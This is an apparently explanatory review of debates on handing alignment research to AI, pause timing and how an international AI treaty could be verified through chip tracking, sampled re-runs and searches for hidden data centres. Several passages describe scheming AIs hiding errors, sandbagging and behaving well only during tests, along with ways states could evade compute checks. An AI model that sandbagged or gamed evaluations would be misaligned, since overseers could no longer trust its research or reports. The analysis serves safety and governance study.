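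Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because he thinks people can evaluate some alignment research well and use it to improve their evaluation of the rest. He distinguishes three ways evaluation can fail when the AI is not scheming: sycophancy towards the evaluators, reward hacking, and what he calls cluelessness, where the evaluators have no idea what to make of the AI's work.

How likely these failures are depends on the kind of research. The easiest work to judge aims to raise a number, such as a score on an honesty benchmark. The next easiest is what Carlsmith calls "normal science", in which people have to interpret experiments but can test an interpretation by running more of them. Much alignment research is like this. For example, researchers have found that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Others can repeat that experiment and change the code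 to test an explanation of the result. Alignment researchers also have better access to their subject than most scientists do, since they can look inside a model and run many experiments quickly.

Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate. Carlsmith uses the term for research that people cannot check with experiments or formal proof when they need to rely on it, so they can only think and argue about it. Examples include alignment strategies for systems that do not exist yet and many attempts to define agency or identify new threats. The theory of relativity does not count, although it was a great conceptual advance, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. People have a poor record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions, as philosophy and politics show.

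Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can rely mostly on empirical work to build the first AI that can do expert-level alignment research. They could then use large amounts of automated empirical research to find out which methods of evaluating conceptual work are reliable.

He concedes that even the safety case for that first AI is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk. He expects this to need much less new conceptual work than superintelligence would, perhaps little enough for people to do most of it. Bowkis and colleagues see combining the evidence as one of the points where a catastrophic mistake is most likely. Both sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about how far human judgement can be trusted at this step. The experiments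 so far don't settle the disagreement, because people chose the measures of success in the ones that went well.

### Carlsmith's remedies

Evaluators can examine a piece of research or the process that produced it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi. The detective believes it partly because of the story itself and partly because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

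Developers can use AI to help people judge the research itself, an approach known as scalable oversight. They might break a large question into smaller ones, or have two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques can work for research of any difficulty. For example, a large team of untrained online workers would probably be unable to judge new research in string theory, however well the task was divided. But he points out that the immediate goal is to evaluate work at the level of top human experts, which should be easier than evaluating superhuman work.

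Bowkis and colleagues add two problems. The first is that some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the next agent. The second is that no existing method combines the answers satisfactorily. A debate typically breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so that one false step is enough to refute it, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

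To judge the process, researchers can study how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks they can evaluate to tasks they cannot. They could train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, see how it does on difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how it will do on difficulty 3. They could also try to read its reasoning or internal states to see whether it is trying to do the task well. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm the prediction on tasks where nobody knows the answer. For example, training an AI to predict the results of today's honesty tests may not teach it to design a good test if the current ones do not measure honesty.

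An AI's alignment research needs stricter checks if the AI may be deliberately sabotaging it than if it only makes honest mistakes. A scheming AI could hide errors that would surface only much later. It could also withhold good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging, and a reviewer who can tell good work from bad would still not know that better work was possible. Studying how the AI's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't does not help, because a schemer can behave well on the tasks they can check.

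Carlsmith sees three ways developers might get useful alignment research from AIs despite the risk of scheming. The first AIs capable of expert alignment research might not scheme, which he finds plausible if they resemble current models. If they would scheme by default, developers might detect and prevent it. Failing that, developers might extract useful work from AIs they suspect of scheming, while restricting what those AIs can do. He calls this last option scary and says developers should first look for another plan, such as capability restraint. If they tried the last option anyway, they would need to judge the research on its own merits, so he has more hope for empirical work than for conceptual work.

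### MIRI's case against relying on automation

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), MIRI responds to the suggestion that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. MIRI grants that this might work if companies had detailed plans and were far more cautious than they are now, but calls relying on it an "irresponsible gamble".

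One problem is that the first AIs that match people across all fields may be unable to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly. More capable AIs would have a better chance, but building them carries a greater risk of catastrophic misalignment. Carlsmith's proposed way out of this dilemma is a "sweet spot", a stretch of development in which AIs are capable enough to do the work but not yet too dangerous to build. MIRI has not ruled out such a stretch, but no one has shown that it exists.

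MIRI's other reason is that either the early AIs would already have to be aligned, or people would have to get useful research out of misaligned ones. MIRI considers each of these unlikely at first sight, and thinks people would struggle to justify confidence in either. The point about confidence is more persuasive. Whether early AIs will be aligned is an open question, which MIRI does not argue at length. But even if they are, developers need grounds for believing it, so they face the problem of the overall safety assessment again.

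The treaty paper also says that alignment research has made little progress. Since then, AI agents have reduced ten familiar failures in small models. This weakens any claim that automation cannot contribute, but it has little bearing on MIRI's two reasons, because people already knew what those failures were and how to measure them.

### Replies to the pessimists

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could not have found, and running a test suite takes less skill than writing the program. This is grounds for optimism about checking an AI's experiments, code and mathematics. It helps less with an overall assessment that the next system has no hidden objective, because reviewers can check every experiment cited and still not notice that a necessary one is missing.

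Another reply is that human researchers face the same problems. Carlsmith points out that anybody who thinks people could solve alignment on their own must believe that people can recognise a solution. He also notes that this reply is weakened because people usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work, but may lack such evidence about an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an AI should meet.

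The comparison with human research matters more if the alternative to automation is too little research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI begins to improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, says the companies fear that humanity would otherwise be "left in the dust". If AI progress will continue at full speed regardless, flawed automated research may be better than slow human research. MIRI rejects that premise because it proposes stopping AI progress.

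The most practical reply is to build trust on tasks with known answers. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent string theory results from an AI's training, then testing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, including one where one team tells an agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them.

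If a review process catches every planted error in 300 trials, its true miss rate on errors of that kind is probably below 1%, because a process that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect record. This result doesn't extend to errors that nobody has thought of, so the tests could fail to reveal a shared blind spot. A scheming AI might also recognise the tests and behave well until they were over. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay on Substack, warns that a handover which goes well at first could make people complacent.

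These tests therefore support extending trust gradually, from work that people can check to work slightly beyond what they can check. They give much weaker support for trusting an AI's assessment of a system far more capable than any that people have been able to study.

### Which inspection tasks have checkable answers

Much of verification consists of crisp tasks. If an AI inspector reports that a declared data centre holds 40,000 chips, people can recount the chips in a random sample of racks. They can also re-run a sample of the logged work. If the record of a training run is genuine, they can calculate from it whether the run exceeded an agreed compute limit.

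Governments could even test an inspector's reports that nothing is wrong by staging violations. A government could hide a thousand of its own chips, or disguise a training run as ordinary use of a finished model, and see whether the inspector noticed. The staged violation could be as large and as well hidden as a real one without doing harm. Developers cannot test a safety assessment this way, because nobody can safely build a scheming superintelligence to see whether the assessment catches it. Some doubt about the inspector would remain, because a rival might hide a violation better.

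Other tasks have no such answer key. To enforce MIRI's proposed treaty, inspectors would need to know that a country had no secret data centres. They would also need to establish that researchers were not working on forbidden topics, so somebody would have to decide whether a new algorithm was an advance towards superintelligence or a harmless improvement to a narrow tool. Experts could disagree in good faith, and the governments involved would have a stake in the answer. Judging what a newly trained model can do is also difficult, because the model might hide its abilities.

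Correlated errors matter here as well, although inspectors have more varied evidence than alignment researchers do. Power readings, supply-chain records and whistleblowers can all be wrong, but usually for different reasons, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement among ten papers by copies of one agent. Much of this advantage would disappear if a single AI interpreted all the evidence, because a blind spot in that AI could affect its reading of every source. If the two sides used different AIs, those AIs would probably share fewer errors but still some, judging by the errors different models shared in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

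A treaty of this kind would eventually need an overall safety assessment too. MIRI wants the restrictions to last until, among other things, there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments would then have to judge the alignment research itself. Even if an AI had always counted chips correctly, that would give them little reason to trust its assessment of the research.

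## Research time that more AI labour cannot shorten

Even if people can check an AI's alignment research, the research may not be finished in time. Some steps can run in parallel, so a developer can finish them sooner by running more copies of an AI. Others have to wait for earlier steps to finish. Serial time is the calendar time that a chain of such steps takes.

Suppose a team trains a model for three months, studies it for one month, and uses the results to plan the next training run. The team completes three rounds a year. If AI researchers did the studying instantly, it would complete four, and adding more AI researchers would not raise that number unless they could also shorten the training.

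AI can speed up some serial steps because they consist of thinking. An AI that thinks five times as fast as a person and works 24 hours a day instead of eight does 15 months of a person's thinking in a month. The hardest steps to shorten are those that have to wait for something other than thinking.

### What keeps research serial

Training is one such step, because a model learns through a long sequence of small updates, each of which starts from the result of the last. Extra chips can speed up each update or let it use more data, but the returns diminish, and the largest training runs take months. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment largely avoided this wait because they trained only small models. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which would have required doing that training first.

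Researchers also need the results of one experiment to choose the next. They can sometimes avoid this wait by running every possible follow-up at the same time as the first experiment. If each experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, covering three steps takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments instead of three. Covering ten steps takes 1,023. This method also fails when a result surprises everyone, because nobody will have planned the right follow-up.

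Nobody can test a model before it exists. Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks have to be chosen again for each model, since tasks become easier as models improve. Agents could draft new tests in advance, but developers would still have to train the model, test it, fix any problems they found and test it again. If each generation of AI helps to align the next, these delays add up.

Human review is also slow, because experts can check only so much work at a time. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes two models of AI's contribution. In the additive model, human and AI work add up towards the fixed amount of research that alignment requires. In the multiplicative model, human experts manage AI "grad students", and the experts' capacity to oversee the work increasingly limits progress. If 20 reviewers can each examine two papers a week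 properly, a thousand papers will take them 25 weeks, even if AIs wrote all the papers in an afternoon. Developers could recruit more reviewers, but training an expert takes years, and AI reviewers would help only to the extent that people had grounds to trust them.

Carlsmith takes some comfort that problems with evaluating AI work also slow down capabilities research and other kinds of automation, so companies stand to make money from solving them. But he warns that solutions developed for other sciences could come after much of the time needed for alignment research has gone.

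Finally, institutions take time to adopt what researchers discover. A company with a better training method has to persuade its managers, rebuild its systems and teach its staff, and regulators may then have to write new standards. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers of this general kind limit automated alignment research more than intelligence does. It criticises forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, because they assume that research output will grow along with AI capability. Institutions are probably a serious constraint, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that they are the main one. AI agents did poorly at open-ended research even with money, computing power and time left over, so their abilities were a bottleneck too.

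### How much a serial remainder matters

Amdahl's law shows how the slow steps limit a whole project. It comes from an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose AI makes 80% of alignment research 50 times faster but cannot speed up the other 20%. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6, so ten years of research would take about 2.2 years. Two of those years are work that AI cannot speed up, so even an infinitely fast AI would save only about two more months.

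| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time for a ten-year project if AI is 50 times faster | Time if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 8 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |

Once AI is fast, shrinking the serial part shortens a project more than making the AI faster. In the 80% example, halving the serial part to 10% would cut the project to about 1.2 years. AI might help with this by finding small experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones.

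Nobody has measured *p* for alignment research, so the 80% is only an illustration. The law also assumes that the project stays the same. With very cheap AI labour, researchers would probably plan it differently and run more experiments at once, even if many turned out to be unnecessary.

### Diminishing returns to compute

Developers could also try to speed up safety research by giving it more chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper dated November, includes this choice in a model of how long rival states could sustain a pause. In the model, safety knowledge grows each month by

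*σ* × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = *ψ* + (1 − *ψ*) × (*s* ÷ *s*₀)^*α*

Here *s* is the share of a developer's compute that goes to safety research, and *s*₀ is the ordinary share, 5%. *σ* is how much the developer learns in a month at that share. *ψ* is the fraction of ordinary learning that needs no dedicated compute, and *α* determines how quickly returns diminish. Gan sets both *ψ* and *α* to one half.

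If the developer quadruples the safety share to 20%, then *y* = 0.5 + 0.5 × √4 = 1.5. Learning is 1.5 times as fast, so a year's worth takes eight months. To double the speed of learning, the developer would have to give safety 45% of its compute. Giving safety all of its compute would make learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

More knowledge makes every later level of capability less dangerous. A year of research at the ordinary share cuts the monthly risk of catastrophe at those levels to about 36% of what it would have been, and a year at the quadrupled share to about 21%.

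Gan presents these numbers as a scenario. He assumes the values of *ψ*, *α* and the ordinary share, and chooses *σ* so that the model matches a target from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures are themselves judgements. Other assumptions would give very different answers. Quadrupling the share would double the speed if all learning needed dedicated compute, and would quadruple it if returns also did not diminish.

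Two other choices make calendar time especially important in Gan's model. Learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on total compute, even though the total doubles every six months. The formula also allows *σ* to change as AI becomes more capable, but Gan holds it constant. A month of research on a weak AI model therefore produces as much learning as a month on a strong one, an assumption many alignment researchers would dispute.

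### Whether calendar time is the scarce input

*A note about differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats serial time as a critical resource. In its toy example, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, so even an unlimited supply of researchers would need 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few, even if that work contributes a lot to the 900 person-years of parallel research.

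The example shows why long pieces of serial work would matter, but it isn't evidence that alignment requires any. It also assumes that humans do the research. An AI that could do 15 months of thinking in a month would finish 25 years of pure thinking in under two years. The argument is much stronger if those 25 years are mostly spent waiting for experiments.

MIRI's treaty paper recommends that governments prepare for a long halt, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. It warns that about five years might not be enough.

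One reader of the treaty paper objected that progress depends on compute, money and talent as well as serial time, and also on smarter AIs, which can assist researchers and are more informative to experiment on. On this view, an extra year is more useful if researchers have capable models to work with, and a halt that came too early or banned all AI research could last many years while people learned little. Some opponents of a pause go further and predict that alignment research would stagnate. They point out that researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and argue that much of their theoretical work from that time does not apply to modern systems.

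Another reader defended MIRI's approach. This reader expected that developers would already have reached the limit of what was safe to build by the time any international deal took effect. In the reader's view, researchers could still get much more help from models of roughly that level, but fundamentally smarter assistants would be unacceptably dangerous.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that a year of safety research may achieve more at some times than at others. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on precursors. Once it does, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5%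 a year for five years. A 50% risk would drop to about 26% in the first 1.3 years and to only about 20% over the next five. Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

The 2026 experiments partly support the view that better models make time more valuable, because the much weaker agents of a few years earlier could hardly have attempted the same work. But the experiments left out most of the steps that force research to proceed in sequence.

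Time with highly capable models may be scarce. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* predicts that once AI can speed up alignment research more than threefold, superintelligence will be only months or years away, although collective slow-downs could lengthen that period. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* offers a guess that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth something like 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If so, extending that time from one year to two would be worth as much as extending it from four to eight.

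The timing of a pause therefore matters as much as its length. Researchers would probably learn more from a one-year pause late in AI development than from one early on, but developers take on more danger by continuing to that point, and they may misjudge when to stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, propose using the time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it involves changing biological brains. AI could speed up the early research, but the enhanced people would still think at biological speed, and there would be few of them. Software copies of human brains could work faster and in larger numbers, but Carlsmith expects the slow laboratory work needed to create them, even with AI help, to take longer than building capable automated alignment researchers.

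### What waiting costs

If safe superintelligence would save lives, some people would die because of a delay. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. A better surgeon may come along, but the patient could die while waiting.

His analysis counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

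Developers could also wait while research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any adjustment for quality of life or for people caring less about the distant future. Safety progress of 10% a year means that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Safety progress | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
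|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An average of 40 more years of life corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces AI risk by more than the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. With safety progress of 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19%. When progress is very slow, launching at once is often better, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

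The best delay depends on what people value. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, it rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount future years of life by 3% a year. It falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good. With progress of only 1% a year, the same 3% discount changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

Carlsmith asks how fast the risk from misaligned AI must fall to justify another year's delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so he puts an average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or roughly 10% over a century. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by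 between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower end applies to someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival, and the upper end to someone concerned mainly with people alive now. Carlsmith thinks research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

He suspects that Bostrom's 2.5% is too high but has not fully worked out why their figures differ. One reason is that 2.5% is an average over people's remaining lives, so it includes the higher death rates of old age. For a delay of a few years, the current death rate is a better guide. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of about 0.8% a year. That rate would rise over several decades as today's population aged. Using 0.75% in Bostrom's model anyway roughly doubles the best delay for a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, from 9.4 years to about 20.

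Counting future generations affects the result even more. It makes the 0.1-point threshold more relevant and generally favours waiting longer. Bostrom leaves them for later work, while Carlsmith considers ignoring them a glaring moral omission in a decision that could end humanity.

Carlsmith's estimate assumes an ideal pause that works everywhere and ends when the evidence supports resuming development. The case for waiting weakens if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime, for example because AI makes biological weapons easier to build. He also warns against requiring near-certainty before development resumes, because the last small reductions in AI risk may not be worth the further delay. MIRI's requirement of an established consensus on alignment methods could cause this problem if consensus came long after most of the risk had gone.

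Both approaches depend on how fast research would reduce the risk, and nobody knows that. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50%, the best delay would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9 if AI labour raised safety progress from 10% to 50% a year. If automation succeeded, a much shorter agreement could therefore be enough, but states would still have to keep to it for years.

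## What a verification regime must check and which checks AI could carry out

To keep to an agreement for years, each state would need steady evidence of what the others were doing. Most proposals rely on AI chips for that evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because developers cannot build frontier AI without it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that other inputs are harder to account for, because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

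Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. A state could break the rules in a declared data centre by misreporting the work it did there, or by reporting the work accurately and hoping nobody noticed that it was forbidden. It could also leave some work out of its report, or build another data centre that it doesn't declare.

A cheater needs only one of these methods to succeed, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch a false report 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. A rational cheater would hide a data centre, so spending more on checking reports would not help.

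Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This limit spares ordinary users from inspection but leaves out small experiments, which a treaty like MIRI's would need to cover because it bans some research as well as large training runs. Inspectors under such a treaty would have to find out where the chips are, what the declared ones are doing, whether there are undeclared sites, what the resulting models can do, and whether anyone is doing banned research.

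### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle address every kind of large-scale cheating by itself, so the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and log their own activity | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
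| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up to the total | The analysis has unsolved technical problems and probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
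| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers are not completely independent, though. A small, loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

With little preparation, states could start using the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. Their assessment draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

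*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. They could already verify an agreement to pool resources, and could verify rules about work in data centres after a few years of serious effort. According to the report, some activities, especially the use of AI in weapons, will probably remain hard to verify for both technical and political reasons. It also concludes that research and policy decisions made now can improve the prospects for later agreements.

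Harack and colleagues deliberately made their task harder by assuming that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. Their optimism about data centres therefore does not depend on a cooperative world, but it does depend on preparatory work, because they judge that states could not verify such rules today.

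*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms. It found that most of those ready now help a government monitor companies or control their access to chips. The mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still require years of research.

### Where the chips are

The simplest way to find out where chips are is for states to declare their data centres and let inspectors visit. The inspectors would count the chips, examine some for tampering and install cameras. A registry could track each new chip from the factory to its data centre, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium.

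Few companies would have to take part in the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. They consider it technically feasible to track every new AI chip. If tracking failed, governments could stop production because so few factories are involved.

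Chips could also report their own location through signal delays. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. He rates it as near-term, but a version that could withstand determined tampering needs more research.

Physical inspection is possible now but takes a lot of labour, and a visit shows only what was there that day. AI could partly cover the time between visits by monitoring camera footage for chips being moved. It could also compare serial numbers with invoices, customs records and repair logs, and flag chips that seem to be missing or in two places at once. People can check these findings by inspecting the racks.

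AI cannot make up for missing access or false records. If no camera covers a room, a better video model will not reveal what is inside. Someone also has to open a sample of machines to confirm that the chips match their labels.

### What declared chips are used for

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. One way is to classify its work from outward signs such as power use and network traffic, because training a large model usually looks different from running a finished one. MIRI suggests that operators give inspectors temporary access to sample workloads, so that inspectors can learn what permitted work looks like.

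According to Ansari, machine-learning classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy would be too low to support an accusation. If a data centre ran 10,000 jobs, ten of them banned, and the classifier was wrong about 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten banned jobs and about 500 innocent ones. Such a tool is useful for deciding which jobs to examine more closely.

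Re-running the work gives stronger evidence. The operator logs the inputs, code and outputs of each piece of work and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry, which would no longer match if anyone later changed the entry. Inspectors choose some entries at random, repeat the calculations on a computer they trust, and compare the results. To check a long training run, they can start from one saved copy of the model and see whether the declared data and code produce the next saved copy.

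Inspectors do not need to repeat everything. Suppose a share *f* of the pieces of work breaks the rules, and inspectors re-run *n* pieces. The chance that any one piece is innocent is 1 − *f*, so

chance of catching at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the work is in breach and inspectors check 300 random samples, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The formula doesn't include the total amount of work, so for a given share of violations, 300 samples are about as effective in a data centre that has done ten million pieces of work as in one that has done ten thousand. Inspectors can therefore check only a small fraction of the work at a large data centre.

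Detecting smaller violations takes many more samples. If only 0.1% of the work is in breach, 300 samples catch it about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. A violation concentrated in a few very large pieces of work would also be easy to miss, so inspectors would have to limit the size of each piece or sample large ones more often.

The formula also assumes that operators cannot predict which entries inspectors will choose, and that a re-run always exposes any violation in the entry. If re-runs exposed only half of the violations sampled, the chance of detecting a breach affecting 1% of entries with 300 samples would fall from 95% to about 78%.

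Checks can also raise false alarms, because chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, for example if they add the numbers in a different order. If honest work failed to match once in a thousand times, checking 300 samples would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. Operators can use slower software that always gives the same result, or record enough detail for inspectors to reproduce the original calculation.

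Inspectors may be able to deter cheating without making it impossible. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, applies an idea from cryptography about cheaters who want to stay hidden. The risk deters them if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the gain from cheating. If a state would lose three times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above one third would deter it. A state that expected cheating to bring it superintelligence first might accept a much higher risk.

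The most important assumption is that the log is complete, because sampling it cannot reveal work that the operator left out. Inspectors would therefore also estimate the chips' total work, using power meters or network taps, and compare it with the log. Their estimate would have a margin of error. If that margin were 2%, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could leave out the work of 2,000 chips without being detected.

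Some proposals would check only totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the split between training and running models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that this is probably not enough. Two training runs can use the same amount of compute and produce very different models.

Ordinary software can do most of this checking, since it only has to draw a random sample and compare two outputs. AI would be more useful for understanding the work. A re-run shows that the declared program produced the declared result, but someone must still decide whether the rules allowed that program, and its author may have made it hard to read. An AI could read much more code than human experts could. It could also flag suspicious entries, but inspectors should still draw some samples at random, because the formula applies only to those.

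Operators will not want a rival's inspectors to see their code and models. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and that checks the code and models without revealing them. The two sides would have to agree on a site, build the data centre, and inspect its equipment before any checks could begin.

### What Plan A's verification would cost

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines several of these methods in Plan A, a proposed deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the deal but does not predict that it will happen. Part of the verification scheme has to let data centres run finished models while stopping them from training new ones.

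The group expects this to be cheap. It estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $20 million to $200 million for one that costs $20 billion.

The simplest measure would limit how much data each rack of chips can exchange with others. Standard training requires chips to exchange large updates constantly, while a finished model can answer most questions with much less traffic. But training methods that need less communication are improving, and there is little evidence about how well they work on the largest models. The limit would also have to allow legitimate uses that produce a lot of data, such as generating video.

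Inspectors could also have each rack's memory erased regularly, so that nobody could use the rack to build up a new model over time. In an early test by the company Amodo Design, provably erasing one rack took about a day and seems to have left a lot of data behind. A data centre could hardly lose a day's work from each rack for every erasure, though engineers have suggested faster methods.

If inspectors control the computer that re-runs samples, they can read the code, but the operator risks losing trade secrets and its users' private data. If the operator controls it, inspectors see only outward features, such as how much data went in and came out and how much calculation happened in between. Researchers are studying whether limits on those features could rule out training and still permit normal use. Where inspectors can read the code, they also need a reliable way to tell training from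 other work. An approved list of models and programs would make this easier, but someone would have to review every addition.

Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the dilemma, because they prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In one set of experiments with very small models, producing a proof took over a million times as much computation as the original work. Checking only a sample of outputs might make even that practical. If each proof took a million times the original computation, a data centre that used 0.1% of its compute on proofs could check about one in every billion pieces of text its models produced. It is not yet clear whether such sparse checking would be enough, or whether the overhead would be as high for large models.

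Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. Important work on physical inspection, the integrity of reports and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The cost estimate is therefore for equipment that engineers still have to develop and test. Even at several times the estimate, the equipment would cost little compared with a data centre, so price is probably a less serious obstacle than getting the equipment to work.

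### Whether undeclared sites exist

Inspectors cannot randomly sample hidden data centres because they have no list of them. They have to search for signs such as unusual cooling equipment, power use, building permits, chip purchases and hiring, and they also depend on people who know about a site to report it.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI to show how much can be learned from public information. Epoch identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It looked only for large facilities and had none of a treaty inspector's powers, so a serious search would find more. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

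Satellites can find the largest data centres fairly reliably, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones are harder to tell apart from other buildings, and there are many more buildings to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if violations come to need less compute, searching for hidden sites will become unworkable before monitoring declared sites or tracking new chips does.

Tracking new chips would make the search for hidden ones easier, because only chips made before the agreement began could be missing from the records. Those hidden chips would gradually become outdated, but better algorithms could let them do more. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can permanently prevent a capability from spreading, but think it may give governments time to prepare defences.

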